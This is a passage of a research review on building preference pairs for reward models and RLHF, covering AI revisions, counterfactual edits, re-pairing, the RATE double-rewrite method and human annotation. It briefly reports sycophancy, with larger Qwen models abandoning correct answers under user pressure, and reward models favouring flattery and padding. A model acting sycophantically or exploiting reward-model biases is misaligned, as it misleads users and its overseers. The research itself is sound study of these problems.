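Qwen3 32B gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and Olmo picked up this difference even though no example in the data showed the assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. Checking each pair for sycophancy would therefore not have found the problem. The chosen answers could be better in every visible way and still make the policy worse in a way nobody had considered.

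### Revising the policy's own answer

Another way to limit unwanted differences is to keep most of the original text. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The policy, Llama 3 8B, answered 32,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer as little as possible while improving its clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision became the chosen example and the original became the rejected one.

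Any benefit from CLAIR might have come simply from GPT-4 Turbo being the stronger model. The team therefore built a second dataset, Stronger Preferred, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch and Llama again produced the rejected ones. The chosen answers in both datasets came from GPT-4 Turbo, but only those in CLAIR stayed close to Llama's original answers.

The researchers measured how close the two answers in a pair were using Jaccard similarity, the share of the pair's distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) that appear in both answers. It averaged 43.11% for CLAIR and 24.35% for Stronger Preferred, but two independent answers from Llama had a similarity of 39.06%. By this measure, a CLAIR revision was only slightly closer to the original than another attempt by the same model, so "minimal" overstates how small the changes were.

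The table shows the change in the policy's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each judged pair consists of two answers from Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo. APO-zero, a training method the team introduced, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO controls only the relative change between them.

| Preference pairs | DPO | APO-zero |
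|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Judged pairs | +4.00 | +4.65 |

The contrast between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred supports the case for revision, because having a strong model write the preferred answer was not enough. But whether CLAIR beat judged pairs depended on the training method, and it did much worse with DPO. The figures are also the best of 18 versions saved during training. Across all 18, CLAIR averaged +2.93 with APO-zero and −1.68 with DPO. On a later version of the benchmark, the training method mattered less, with CLAIR's best results at +5.95 with APO-zero and +5.05 with DPO. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, the best policy trained on judged pairs improved more than the best one trained on CLAIR.

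Stronger Preferred also pairs a strong model with a weaker one, but it made the policy worse with DPO, unlike the Qwen pairs in Geng and colleagues' main experiment. One possible reason is that the Qwen pairs came from a single model family, which may have reduced unwanted differences. This can't be the whole explanation, since Curci and colleagues also used one family within each pair.

A revision can do more than fix an error, as in an example that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give of their own method. The prompt includes a table of restaurants, and Llama states that two of the five are in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrects this to three, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which has little to do with the question.

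### Writing an answer to fit a label

In Shen and colleagues' RMBoost, a language model writes an answer, and the system decides whether a second answer should be better or worse. The model then reads the first answer and writes the second, following a prompt that states this choice and names qualities such as relevance or completeness. In one example, it makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy. An optional AI judge removes pairs that seem to have failed.

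This experiment trained separate reward models, unlike those with CLAIR and delta learning. The table shows how often the reward models based on Gemini Nano 1, a small model, agreed with the preference labels in two test sets. "Mixed" means that the training data also included the original, non-synthetic pairs. Training on the original pairs alone gave 63.7% agreement for answers to questions and 74.6% for summaries.

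| Synthetic pairs | Questions, alone | Questions, mixed | Summaries, alone | Summaries, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 56.3% | 61.3% | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| Best and worst of many samples | 59.4% | 60.9% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Contrasting prompts | 60.2% | 64.1% | 70.7% | 76.6% |
| RMBoost | 61.3% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 77.3% |

Both kinds of constructed pairs did better than judged pairs and improved accuracy when added to the original data, but used alone they did worse than the original data. The small differences deserve caution because all these accuracies are rounded multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. If so, RMBoost's lead over contrasting prompts on summaries, with synthetic data alone, is only two pairs. With the larger Gemini Nano 2 and purely synthetic training data, contrasting prompts were slightly ahead on all three datasets tested.

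Naming the qualities helped more than checking the results. When Shen and colleagues replaced the detailed descriptions with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy on questions with mixed data fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. Removing the judge's check lowered it only to 67.4%. This supports their view that the generator usually follows a specific instruction. But developers have to know which qualities matter before they can name them, which the researchers list as a limitation.

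Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, first studied which qualities people valued in a reply to a student who had made a mistake in mathematics. Four annotators compared replies, discussed their choices and agreed on a ranking. Factual accuracy came first, followed by identifying the mistake and then guiding the student step by step. AI judges were not reliable enough to apply these preferences at scale. The best single models agreed with the human choices 66% of the time, and a combination of three reached 67%.

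The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite existing replies according to a plan. It improved weaker replies in one respect at a time, such as locating the mistake or addressing the student's misunderstanding, and then in every respect at once. It made good replies worse in similar ways, for example by giving away the answer or introducing a factual error. The resulting training set contained 11,346 pairs. Two annotators checked samples of about 126 pairs each and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels.

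These figures are much higher than the 66% for AI judges, but they come from different pairs. A deliberately damaged reply is easier to recognise than the worse of two ordinary replies, and the annotators were assessing labels the system had already proposed. The harder test was whether a reward model trained on the planned pairs could predict which reply humans preferred in each of 414 pairs of existing replies.

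A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters got 69% of these right after training on the synthetic pairs alone. Training on existing replies, ranked by a weighted sum of human ratings, gave 68%. The two versions made mostly different mistakes, but combining all the data gave only 69%. Accuracy rose to 74% with the addition of either just the pairs made by improving how a reply identified and located the mistake, or just those made by better addressing the student's misunderstanding. A general reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 64%.

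The 74% is probably somewhat inflated, because Petukhova and Kochmar tried several combinations on the same test set and reported the best results. Two larger models gained at most one percentage point from the same additions. The labels were almost always right about the planned change, but ordinary replies often differ in several ways. In one case, the weighted ratings favoured a reply that explained the order of operations, while people preferred one that simply asked, "What was your first step?"

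## The case for editing one feature at a time

When a language model is instructed to improve an answer, we know which version a reward model should prefer, but not which change made it better. Some researchers therefore want counterfactual edits to change one feature at a time, as in a controlled experiment, so that the preference can be attributed to that feature. Robotics researchers edit trajectories in the same way, and other researchers select existing pairs that differ on a single criterion.

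Ordinary preference data rarely isolates a feature like this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many leading open reward models are trained on. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model may learn from this to reward lists, even if those answers were better for other reasons.

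The team then had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with the preferences of a reward model trained on the Skywork data (+0.36). Lists were a partial exception, because the reward models' preference for them was fairly close to people's. A feature that looks superficial can therefore still be part of what people want.

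### Causal and spurious features

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, is the most complete version of this approach. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide the features of an answer into causal and spurious ones. Causal features, such as accuracy and relevance, determine how well the answer addresses the question. The rest, such as length and formatting, are spurious. If other people wrote and labelled the answers, the link between accuracy and quality should stay the same, but the link between length and quality might change.

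Spurious features far outnumber the few causal ones, and most are unknown. A developer may think to control for length but overlook a stock opening phrase. Crome edits only causal features, so nobody has to list the spurious ones.

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, identify five causal features and rewrite the answers for one feature at a time. For each feature, the model improved the rejected answer and worsened the chosen answer in that respect only. Each rewrite was then paired with its original, with the better version as the preferred answer. This produced about ten new pairs for every original pair.

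Suppose a rejected summary of a company report gives the wrong revenue and omits the chief executive's resignation. One rewrite corrects only the revenue, and another only adds the resignation. Each is better than the original in one way, so the reward model can learn the value of accuracy and completeness separately.

A language model, Gemini, judges which features are causal and which are spurious. If its list omits a quality that users care about, no edit teaches that quality directly.

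### Ties on an irrelevant question

Even a careful rewrite may change the length or tone. To counter this, Crome takes two answers from an original or edited pair, attaches an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. If the question is how to fold a fitted sheet, neither summary of the company report is any use, and the correct revenue figure no longer matters. Any preference that remains must come from something else, such as length. The loss for these pairs is

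tie loss = −½ × [ln σ(gap) + ln σ(−gap)],

where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. It is lowest when the gap is zero, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

This can separate the two reward models from the earlier example, where one rewarded only the correct figure and the other only longer wording. On the question about the sheet, the first model does not reward the figure, so its gap is 0 and its loss is 0.69. The second still gives the longer summary 2 extra points, so its loss is about 1.13. Training now favours the first model, although nobody specified that length was a problem.

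However, a reward model could satisfy both kinds of pair by rewarding length only in answers that address the question. Srivastava and colleagues similarly write that a model that has wrongly learned to reward bullet points should learn to reward them only when the content is relevant. Bullet points could then still earn undeserved reward in relevant answers.

The team also tried ties that keep the original question. In one version, Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. Adding any kind of tie worked better than using the edits alone. Ties on irrelevant questions gave the best average score on RewardBench. The matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks answers correctly after changes such as paraphrasing, typos or added irrelevant text. But these rewrites often failed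 to match the content exactly, which makes the tie label wrong.

### Which pairs to keep

Crome trains a baseline reward model on only the original pairs and uses it to filter the new ones. It keeps a new pair only if the baseline's predicted probability differs from the label by more than 20 percentage points. When one answer should win, the filter removes the pair if the baseline already gives that answer at least an 80% chance. For a tie, the label is 50%, so the filter keeps the pair only if the baseline gives one answer more than a 70% chance. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

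The filter concentrates training on pairs the model can learn from, but it may also increase the share of mislabeled pairs. If Gemini is asked to improve an answer and makes it worse, a good baseline will rank the original higher, and the filter will keep the pair because that ranking contradicts the label. Automated quality checks may catch some of these errors.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal features and only weakly on the number of spurious ones. Going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 increases the relevant term by only about 40%. The proof assumes that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one, so it doesn't justify ignoring spurious features when edits are imperfect. The researchers include the ties on irrelevant questions because they expect real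 edits to change spurious features too.

### Re-pairing existing answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, had already trained reward models on mismatched questions and answers without using a language model to rewrite anything. For each question, they borrow the answers to two other questions. They label both of the question's own answers as better than any borrowed one, assuming that even the rejected answer is at least acceptable, and they label two borrowed answers as a tie. Each original pair yields 14 new pairs.

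If the chosen answer is longer in 80% of the original pairs, a reward model can get 80% of them right by picking the longer answer. In the new pairs, both long and short answers are preferred for their own question and rejected for others, so length predicts the preferred answer much less well. Adding these pairs and applying a filter like the one Crome later adopted increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

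Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The researchers also used each reward model to select pairs for training a policy with DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the new one, and its answers became about 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit here came from the other pairs.

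In another test, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers and retrained both kinds of reward model. They then added it to some of the candidate answers that each model had to choose from. The model trained on the re-paired data was less likely to favour answers with the phrase.

Because this method uses only existing answers, it can't introduce off-target changes. But many of the comparisons are coarse. Comparing a summary of the company report with a recipe for scrambled eggs doesn't teach a reward model to distinguish $48 million from $84 million. Crome's edits are meant to teach these finer distinctions.

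### How well Crome works

Srivastava and colleagues compared the two methods on the same UltraFeedback data. The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. A pairwise model reads both answers together and predicts which is better, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each answer separately. Chat Hard, safety and reasoning are parts of RewardBench.

| Reward model and data | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
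|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, original pairs | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, original pairs | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 61.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 65.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 69.8% |

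The paper highlights Crome's gains over RRM of up to 5.4 percentage points on average, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. In the table, which averages three training runs, the pairwise model's gains are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1 points, respectively. The Bradley–Terry model's average gain is only 2 points. Crome also did worse than RRM on Chat Hard in three of the six tested combinations of language model and reward model type.

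On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was slightly less accurate than the model trained on the original data (74.0% against about 74.6%). Its small loss on familiar data and gain on unfamiliar data are what one would expect if it had stopped relying on features that predict labels only in UltraFeedback.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from changing one feature at a time. Crome adds text written by Gemini, and RRM doesn't. When the team replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. They take the remaining lead as evidence for the method, but the drop suggests that the generator matters too. Their ablations compare different kinds of ties, but they don't compare edits that change one feature with edits that change several.

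The team also used the pairwise reward models to choose the best of several answers from Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4 compared the selected answers. With four candidates, Crome's choice won 28.1% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's choice and lost 13.9%. With 32 candidates, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. The researchers present the growing margin as evidence that Crome is robust when there are more candidates. But ties became rarer, and Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases.

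In a safety test with harmful prompts, selecting from 32 candidates produced a harmful answer 39.4% of the time with Crome, 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and 41.7% with RRM. With all three, about 6% of harmless prompts received refusals. Selecting from more candidates made harmful answers more common with every reward model. Crome reduced this effect of optimisation but did not remove it, as its rate of harmful answers rose from 32.2% with two candidates to 39.4% with 32. On school mathematics problems, Crome's selections were consistently more accurate than those of both alternatives.

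### Rules in place of free rewriting

Another way to limit off-target changes is to edit with fixed rules. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) does this only to chosen answers. Its rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, shorten some long answers and replace flattering or overconfident phrases. For mathematics and code, stricter rules keep every number and most of the original wording. These edits are meant to change only an answer's presentation and preserve its quality, whereas Crome's edits are meant to change the quality.

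The edited answers don't become new training examples. They measure how much the reward model currently depends on presentation, and training gives less weight to original pairs where this dependence is strong. The weight is

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity),

where sensitivity is the average change in the reward gap, plus a penalty if the edit makes the rejected answer win. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1.5 points, and by 1.1 after the rules have removed its formatting. The sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight. If the lead instead becomes a deficit of 0.2, the gap has changed by 1.7 and the weight falls to the minimum of 10%.

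With Qwen3 4B as the base model, the method raised accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hardest questions, where presentation is a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. The gains were smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model, at 2.0 points overall and 4.6 on the hardest questions. Calculating the weights only once, before training, gave worse results than ordinary training, because an untrained reward model does not yet have the tendencies that the method has to detect.

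Also training on the edited answers lowered the overall RM-Bench score from 73.1% to as low as 71.8%. This weakens the assumption that a useful counterfactual edit is automatically a useful training example. But it doesn't directly test Crome, because these edits add no new examples of better or worse content.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that both RRM and Crome rely entirely on extra data. Their method instead adds a term to the training loss based on how well one can reconstruct the prompt's meaning from the answer. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But a safe refusal can look off-topic by this measure, so they had to switch the term off when the chosen answer scored much worse on it than the rejected one.

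### What else a rewrite changes

Crome depends on a language model changing the intended feature and little else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) rewrote texts with GPT-4o and compared the rewards to measure how a reward model responds to a feature such as positive sentiment. GPT-4o usually changed the sentiment as instructed, but it also corrected typos, tidied the formatting and altered the tone.

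Some changes were much larger. In one chat example, the assistant originally asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was told to change only the sentiment, but it replaced the question with an explanation of the Task Rabbit service. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but much of that increase may have come from answering the user. When GPT-4o rewrote the new answer to be less positive, it kept the explanation, and the reward fell only to 0.094. The apparent effect of sentiment was 0.031 in the first comparison and 0.014 in the second.

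RATE is based on the second comparison. Reber and colleagues compare the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the original feature, rather than with the original text. A language model wrote both rewrites, so they should share any quirks it introduces.

Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 points of reward and correct spelling adds 1, and the rewriter always fixes typos. The table shows what happens to two originals that contain typos.

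| Original | Reward of original | Reward of first rewrite | Reward of second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with typos | 2 | 1 (negative, clean) | 3 (positive, clean) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Negative, with typos | 0 | 3 (positive, clean) | 1 (negative, clean) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

With one rewrite, the improved spelling makes the effect look too small in the first case and too large in the second. If typos are equally common in positive and negative texts, these errors cancel and the average estimate is still 2. But if half the texts are positive with typos and the other half are negative without them, one rewrite gives an average of 1.5, while two rewrites give 2 for both halves.

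### Why two rewrites can cancel the error

The general argument divides the reward into two parts. One part, *f*, depends on the target feature and on things the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The other part, *g*, depends on details the rewriter may change, such as spelling. For an original that has the feature, comparing it with one rewrite gives

true effect + *g*(original details) − *g*(details after first rewrite).

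The last two terms are the error. Comparing the two rewrites gives

true effect + *g*(details after second rewrite) − *g*(details after first rewrite).

If both rewrites tend to produce the same kinds of detail, the last two terms have the same average and cancel when averaged over many texts. The same argument applies to an original without the feature, with the two versions reversed. A single pair may still contain an error, because the rewriter may add a heading in one rewrite and not in the other.

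The first assumption is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. In the example, suppose the rewriter adds exclamation marks when it makes a text positive but not when it makes one negative, and the exclamation marks are worth 0.5 points. Comparing two rewrites then gives an effect of 2.5, and using more texts doesn't remove the error.

The second assumption is that the reward is additive, so the value of the target feature does not depend on the details that the rewriter changes. Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 points to a text with typos and 3 to a clean one. The method compares two rewrites, both without typos, so it estimates the effect as 3 points even if every original contained typos. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average if both assumptions hold, but they don't claim that the assumptions always do.

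One test of the method measured the effect of a film review starting with a vowel, which should be about zero. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. After a second rewrite restored the vowel, the reward was still −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggested no effect. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

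Comparing the rewards of long and short answers suggested much stronger length bias in existing reward models than RATE did. One reward model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias, had improved less on length than this comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

### When the feature doesn't apply

Rewriting a text, even repeatedly, cannot isolate a feature that the text doesn't have. Reber and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to fold clothes uniformly. The original answer is a question, with no clear sentiment, about whether the clothes should all be the same size or perfectly square. After GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

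The two rewrites may have opposite sentiments, but comparing them doesn't help determine how to answer the user. The researchers looked for such cases by reading samples and used only datasets in which the feature consistently made sense. Crome could face the same problem if its generator adds, for example, detailed reasoning to an answer that only needs a date.

In other cases, the feature applies but can't change on its own. One answer in the same chat data listed what a degree in criminal justice could do for a student. The negative version listed what the degree could not do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. This edit changed the factual claims as well as the sentiment. If the original was accurate, the lower reward could reflect the loss of positive wording, the loss of accuracy, or both.

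### Could two rewrites clean training data?

RATE evaluates existing reward models, but its method of rewriting twice might also improve the pairs used to train them. The generator in the earlier example dropped the word "unaudited" whenever it corrected a figure. A second rewrite could put the wrong revenue back into the corrected summary. If it also leaves out "unaudited", the two rewrites differ only in the revenue.

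This use is an inference from RATE, whose experiments did not test it. It would need the first assumption but not the second. If an off-target change is equally common in chosen and rejected answers, it can't help predict the label, whether or not the true reward is additive. The method would require another language model call for every pair. It would also replace a policy's own answer with a second artificial one, which could increase distribution shift.

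There appear to be no published experiments that train a reward model on preference pairs of two such rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a related use, in which a generator degrades an answer, repairs it and labels the repaired version a tie with the original. Training on these ties would teach the reward model to ignore traces of rewriting, but it wouldn't supply a cleaner example of the quality itself.

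Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people pairs made up of a first and a second rewrite, as in RATE. For training, however, they rewrote only the rejected answer, and only once, to give it more of an unwanted feature. This reduced the reward model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% while largely preserving its accuracy on RewardBench. But any other change that the generator regularly makes, such as correcting typos, appears only in the rejected answers, so the reward model could learn to penalise that change too.

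### Anchoring an edit to quoted text

Another remedy is to show the generator where to edit. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. For example, the explanation might be that the higher-scoring answer gives its conclusion first. Another language model checks each answer for this behaviour and quotes the relevant words. If the behaviour is not clearly stronger in the higher-scoring answer, the system discards the explanation. Otherwise, a generator uses the quotations to locate its edits, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the reward rises for the answer that gained the behaviour and falls for the one that lost it.

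The team compared these edits with ordinary rewriting on 50 pairs. Two AI judges scored each edit from 1 to 10 for making the requested change and preserving everything else. For removing a behaviour, one judge's average score rose from 7.97 to 9.32 and the other's from 8.43 to 9.19. Scores for adding a behaviour rose by at most 0.22 points, possibly because there is often nothing to quote when the behaviour is missing. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the quotations from that of discarding unsuitable explanations. One of the judges, GPT-5 mini, also wrote the edits.

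A small edit can still change more than one feature. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer contradicts itself about whether they have "wings or the ability to fly". To make it answer the question directly, the generator adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the reward rises by 2.7 points. When the generator instead moves the conclusion of the better answer from the beginning to the end, without changing what it claims, the reward falls by only 1.3 points. The second edit is a better test of directness because the first, though it keeps almost all the original words, also adds a clear and correct claim.

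He and colleagues then used the explanations to find undesirable habits in reward models, such as favouring padding or formal language. They had GPT-4o add these features to rejected answers and trained the reward models on the resulting pairs. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, one reward model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted edits accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The edits made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for a range of biases, where the same model improved from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on ordinary data.

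## The case for keeping people as the source

Crome uses Gemini to determine which features make an answer good, and AI judges determine which of two answers is better. Some researchers object that people should make these decisions. They would let a model apply a human preference to new examples, or write examples that express it, but not come up with the preference itself. The strength of this objection depends on why a developer asks people for their preferences.

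### Why ask people at all?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who label data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Each role calls for different annotators, instructions and checks. The distinction also helps in deciding when a model could replace human annotators.

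Under extension, annotators try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne classes the work of Stiennon and colleagues as extension because they defined a good summary "according to our judgments". Another example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose developers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A language model could take the same test, and if it passed, replacing the annotators with it would lose little, because their job was to reproduce the designers' preferences. Coyne considers extension suitable for matters of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral.

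When a question has a factual answer, such as the revenue in a company report or the correct dose of a medicine, annotators' judgments are evidence about that answer. Developers should then choose annotators for their expertise, and should prefer a model if it knows more than the available people. But asking one model many times adds less than asking many people. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 92% of the time. If a model is also right 70% of the time, eleven answers from it tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their majority may be right only slightly more often than a single answer.

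Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. If 60% of its members do, the label should be 60%, because a majority vote would record only "offensive" and lose the level of disagreement. A model might predict the 60% accurately, but checking the prediction still requires asking people.

Annotators exercise authority when reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy or refuse to answer. In such cases, the annotators' choices count because the annotators are a representative group of the public, whether or not the choices are correct. A model can't take their place, because predicting how a group would vote doesn't give the model the group's standing.

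Coyne applies the distinction to Constitutional AI, where the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles. The model then interprets a word like "harmful" using its pretraining data, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. Coyne notes that such mixtures are often incoherent in ordinary RLHF. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles are picked by an outside group chosen to be representative, and the model extends that group's judgment. People still supply the preferences, even though nobody labels pairs of responses.

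Developers can also overstate how much authority they have given the public. A company that recruits a representative panel but drops the members who disagree with its staff is still using the panel to extend its own judgment. Coyne warns that claiming public authority in such cases can make the company seem less responsible for harmful outputs.

### When people have no preference to give

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

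The researchers looked for both effects in two datasets where the same person had rated identical or very similar items on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the assistant, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

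These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself could explain part of this, since a careless rating of a clearly harmful prompt can be far too low but only slightly too high. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model.

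They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which covers many of the comparisons used to train reward models. They also extend their criticism to constitutions and AI judges, which also depend on human judgments. If people's ratings are unstable, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence of its quality. Developers often don't check whether ratings are stable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between annotators in their methods sections.

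### Marking what is wrong with an answer

Asking people a more specific question than which answer they prefer can yield more reliable information. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight the passages they liked or disliked and select reasons from a list, such as "it's too wordy". A language model then revised the answer.

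Suppose an annotator marks "$84 million" in a summary as factually wrong and a later sentence as too vague. The model first corrects the figure, then makes the vague sentence in the corrected summary more specific. This produces a chain of three summaries and two preference pairs, with the later summary preferred in each. The researchers had the model fix one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and redo any chain in which an automatic check found changes in several places at once.

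Llama 3.1 8B wrote both the answers and the revisions, and the team then trained the same model. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs. Marking and comparing two answers took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for comparing them alone. The longer task also produces about nine pairs of revisions, so it takes about 44 seconds of human time per pair.

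To compare the resulting policies, four people judged 263 pairs of their answers to new prompts. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings.

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1383 |
| Two sampled answers, compared by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 1525 |
| Original answer and final revision | 1612 |
| Adjacent steps, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 |
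| Adjacent steps, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The policy trained on all the steps is expected to beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. It is expected to beat the one trained on only the original and final answers just 53% of the time, and the difference between those two policies was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising the answers, and dividing the revision into steps added little.

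Because Llama revised its own answers, a stronger generator can't explain the improvement, as it might in CLAIR. But the researchers didn't test having a language model mark the faults, so the experiment doesn't show that people have to do it. No one confirmed that each step improved the answer, either. CH-Wang and colleagues note that an intermediate version may be worse than the original if only half of it has a new style. DPO sometimes failed completely on these pairs, so the team used a variant designed for pairs of similar answers.

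The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. The researchers treat these differences as a range of valid complaints, since nobody was asked to list every fault. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what different readers dislike, but the differences would be a problem if the annotators were supposed to extend a single designer's judgment.

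### Telling a robot what to change

People can also describe an improvement without pointing to an example of it. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a robot's trajectory and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". An ordinary comparison requires watching two trajectories and shows only which is better, while a comment like this also gives a reason.

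The system first has to learn what such sentences mean. It trains on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, whether or not anyone would want that difference. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns each sentence into another list, ψ. Training aligns ψ with the change in φ from the first trajectory to the second. Adding ψ to φ then gives the representation of an imagined trajectory that is like the original except for the requested change.

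The imagined trajectory becomes the chosen example and the real one the rejected example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this preference is

σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)).

The person could also have asked for something else, such as a faster movement. The system therefore treats the requested change as more helpful than the alternatives, and adds pairs in which φ + ψ is preferred to φ + ψ′, where ψ′ represents a different sentence. In simulation, using both kinds of pair worked better than using either alone.

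If the reward were a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, the original trajectory would cancel out of the first comparison, leaving only the reward for ψ. The robot would learn that farther from the stove is better, but not how far is enough. Yang and colleagues instead use a neural network for the reward, and the network can learn a limit if people give different feedback at different distances.

Ten people tried the language method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. In a survey afterwards, they rated it 23.9% higher on average than learning from comparisons. They also spent 11.3% less time on each query, even though they had to type. Nine found the language method time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight against six). The system can use only feedback about objects that appeared in its training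 data, so a user can't tell the robot to avoid a new object.

### Human labels as a guide for AI labels

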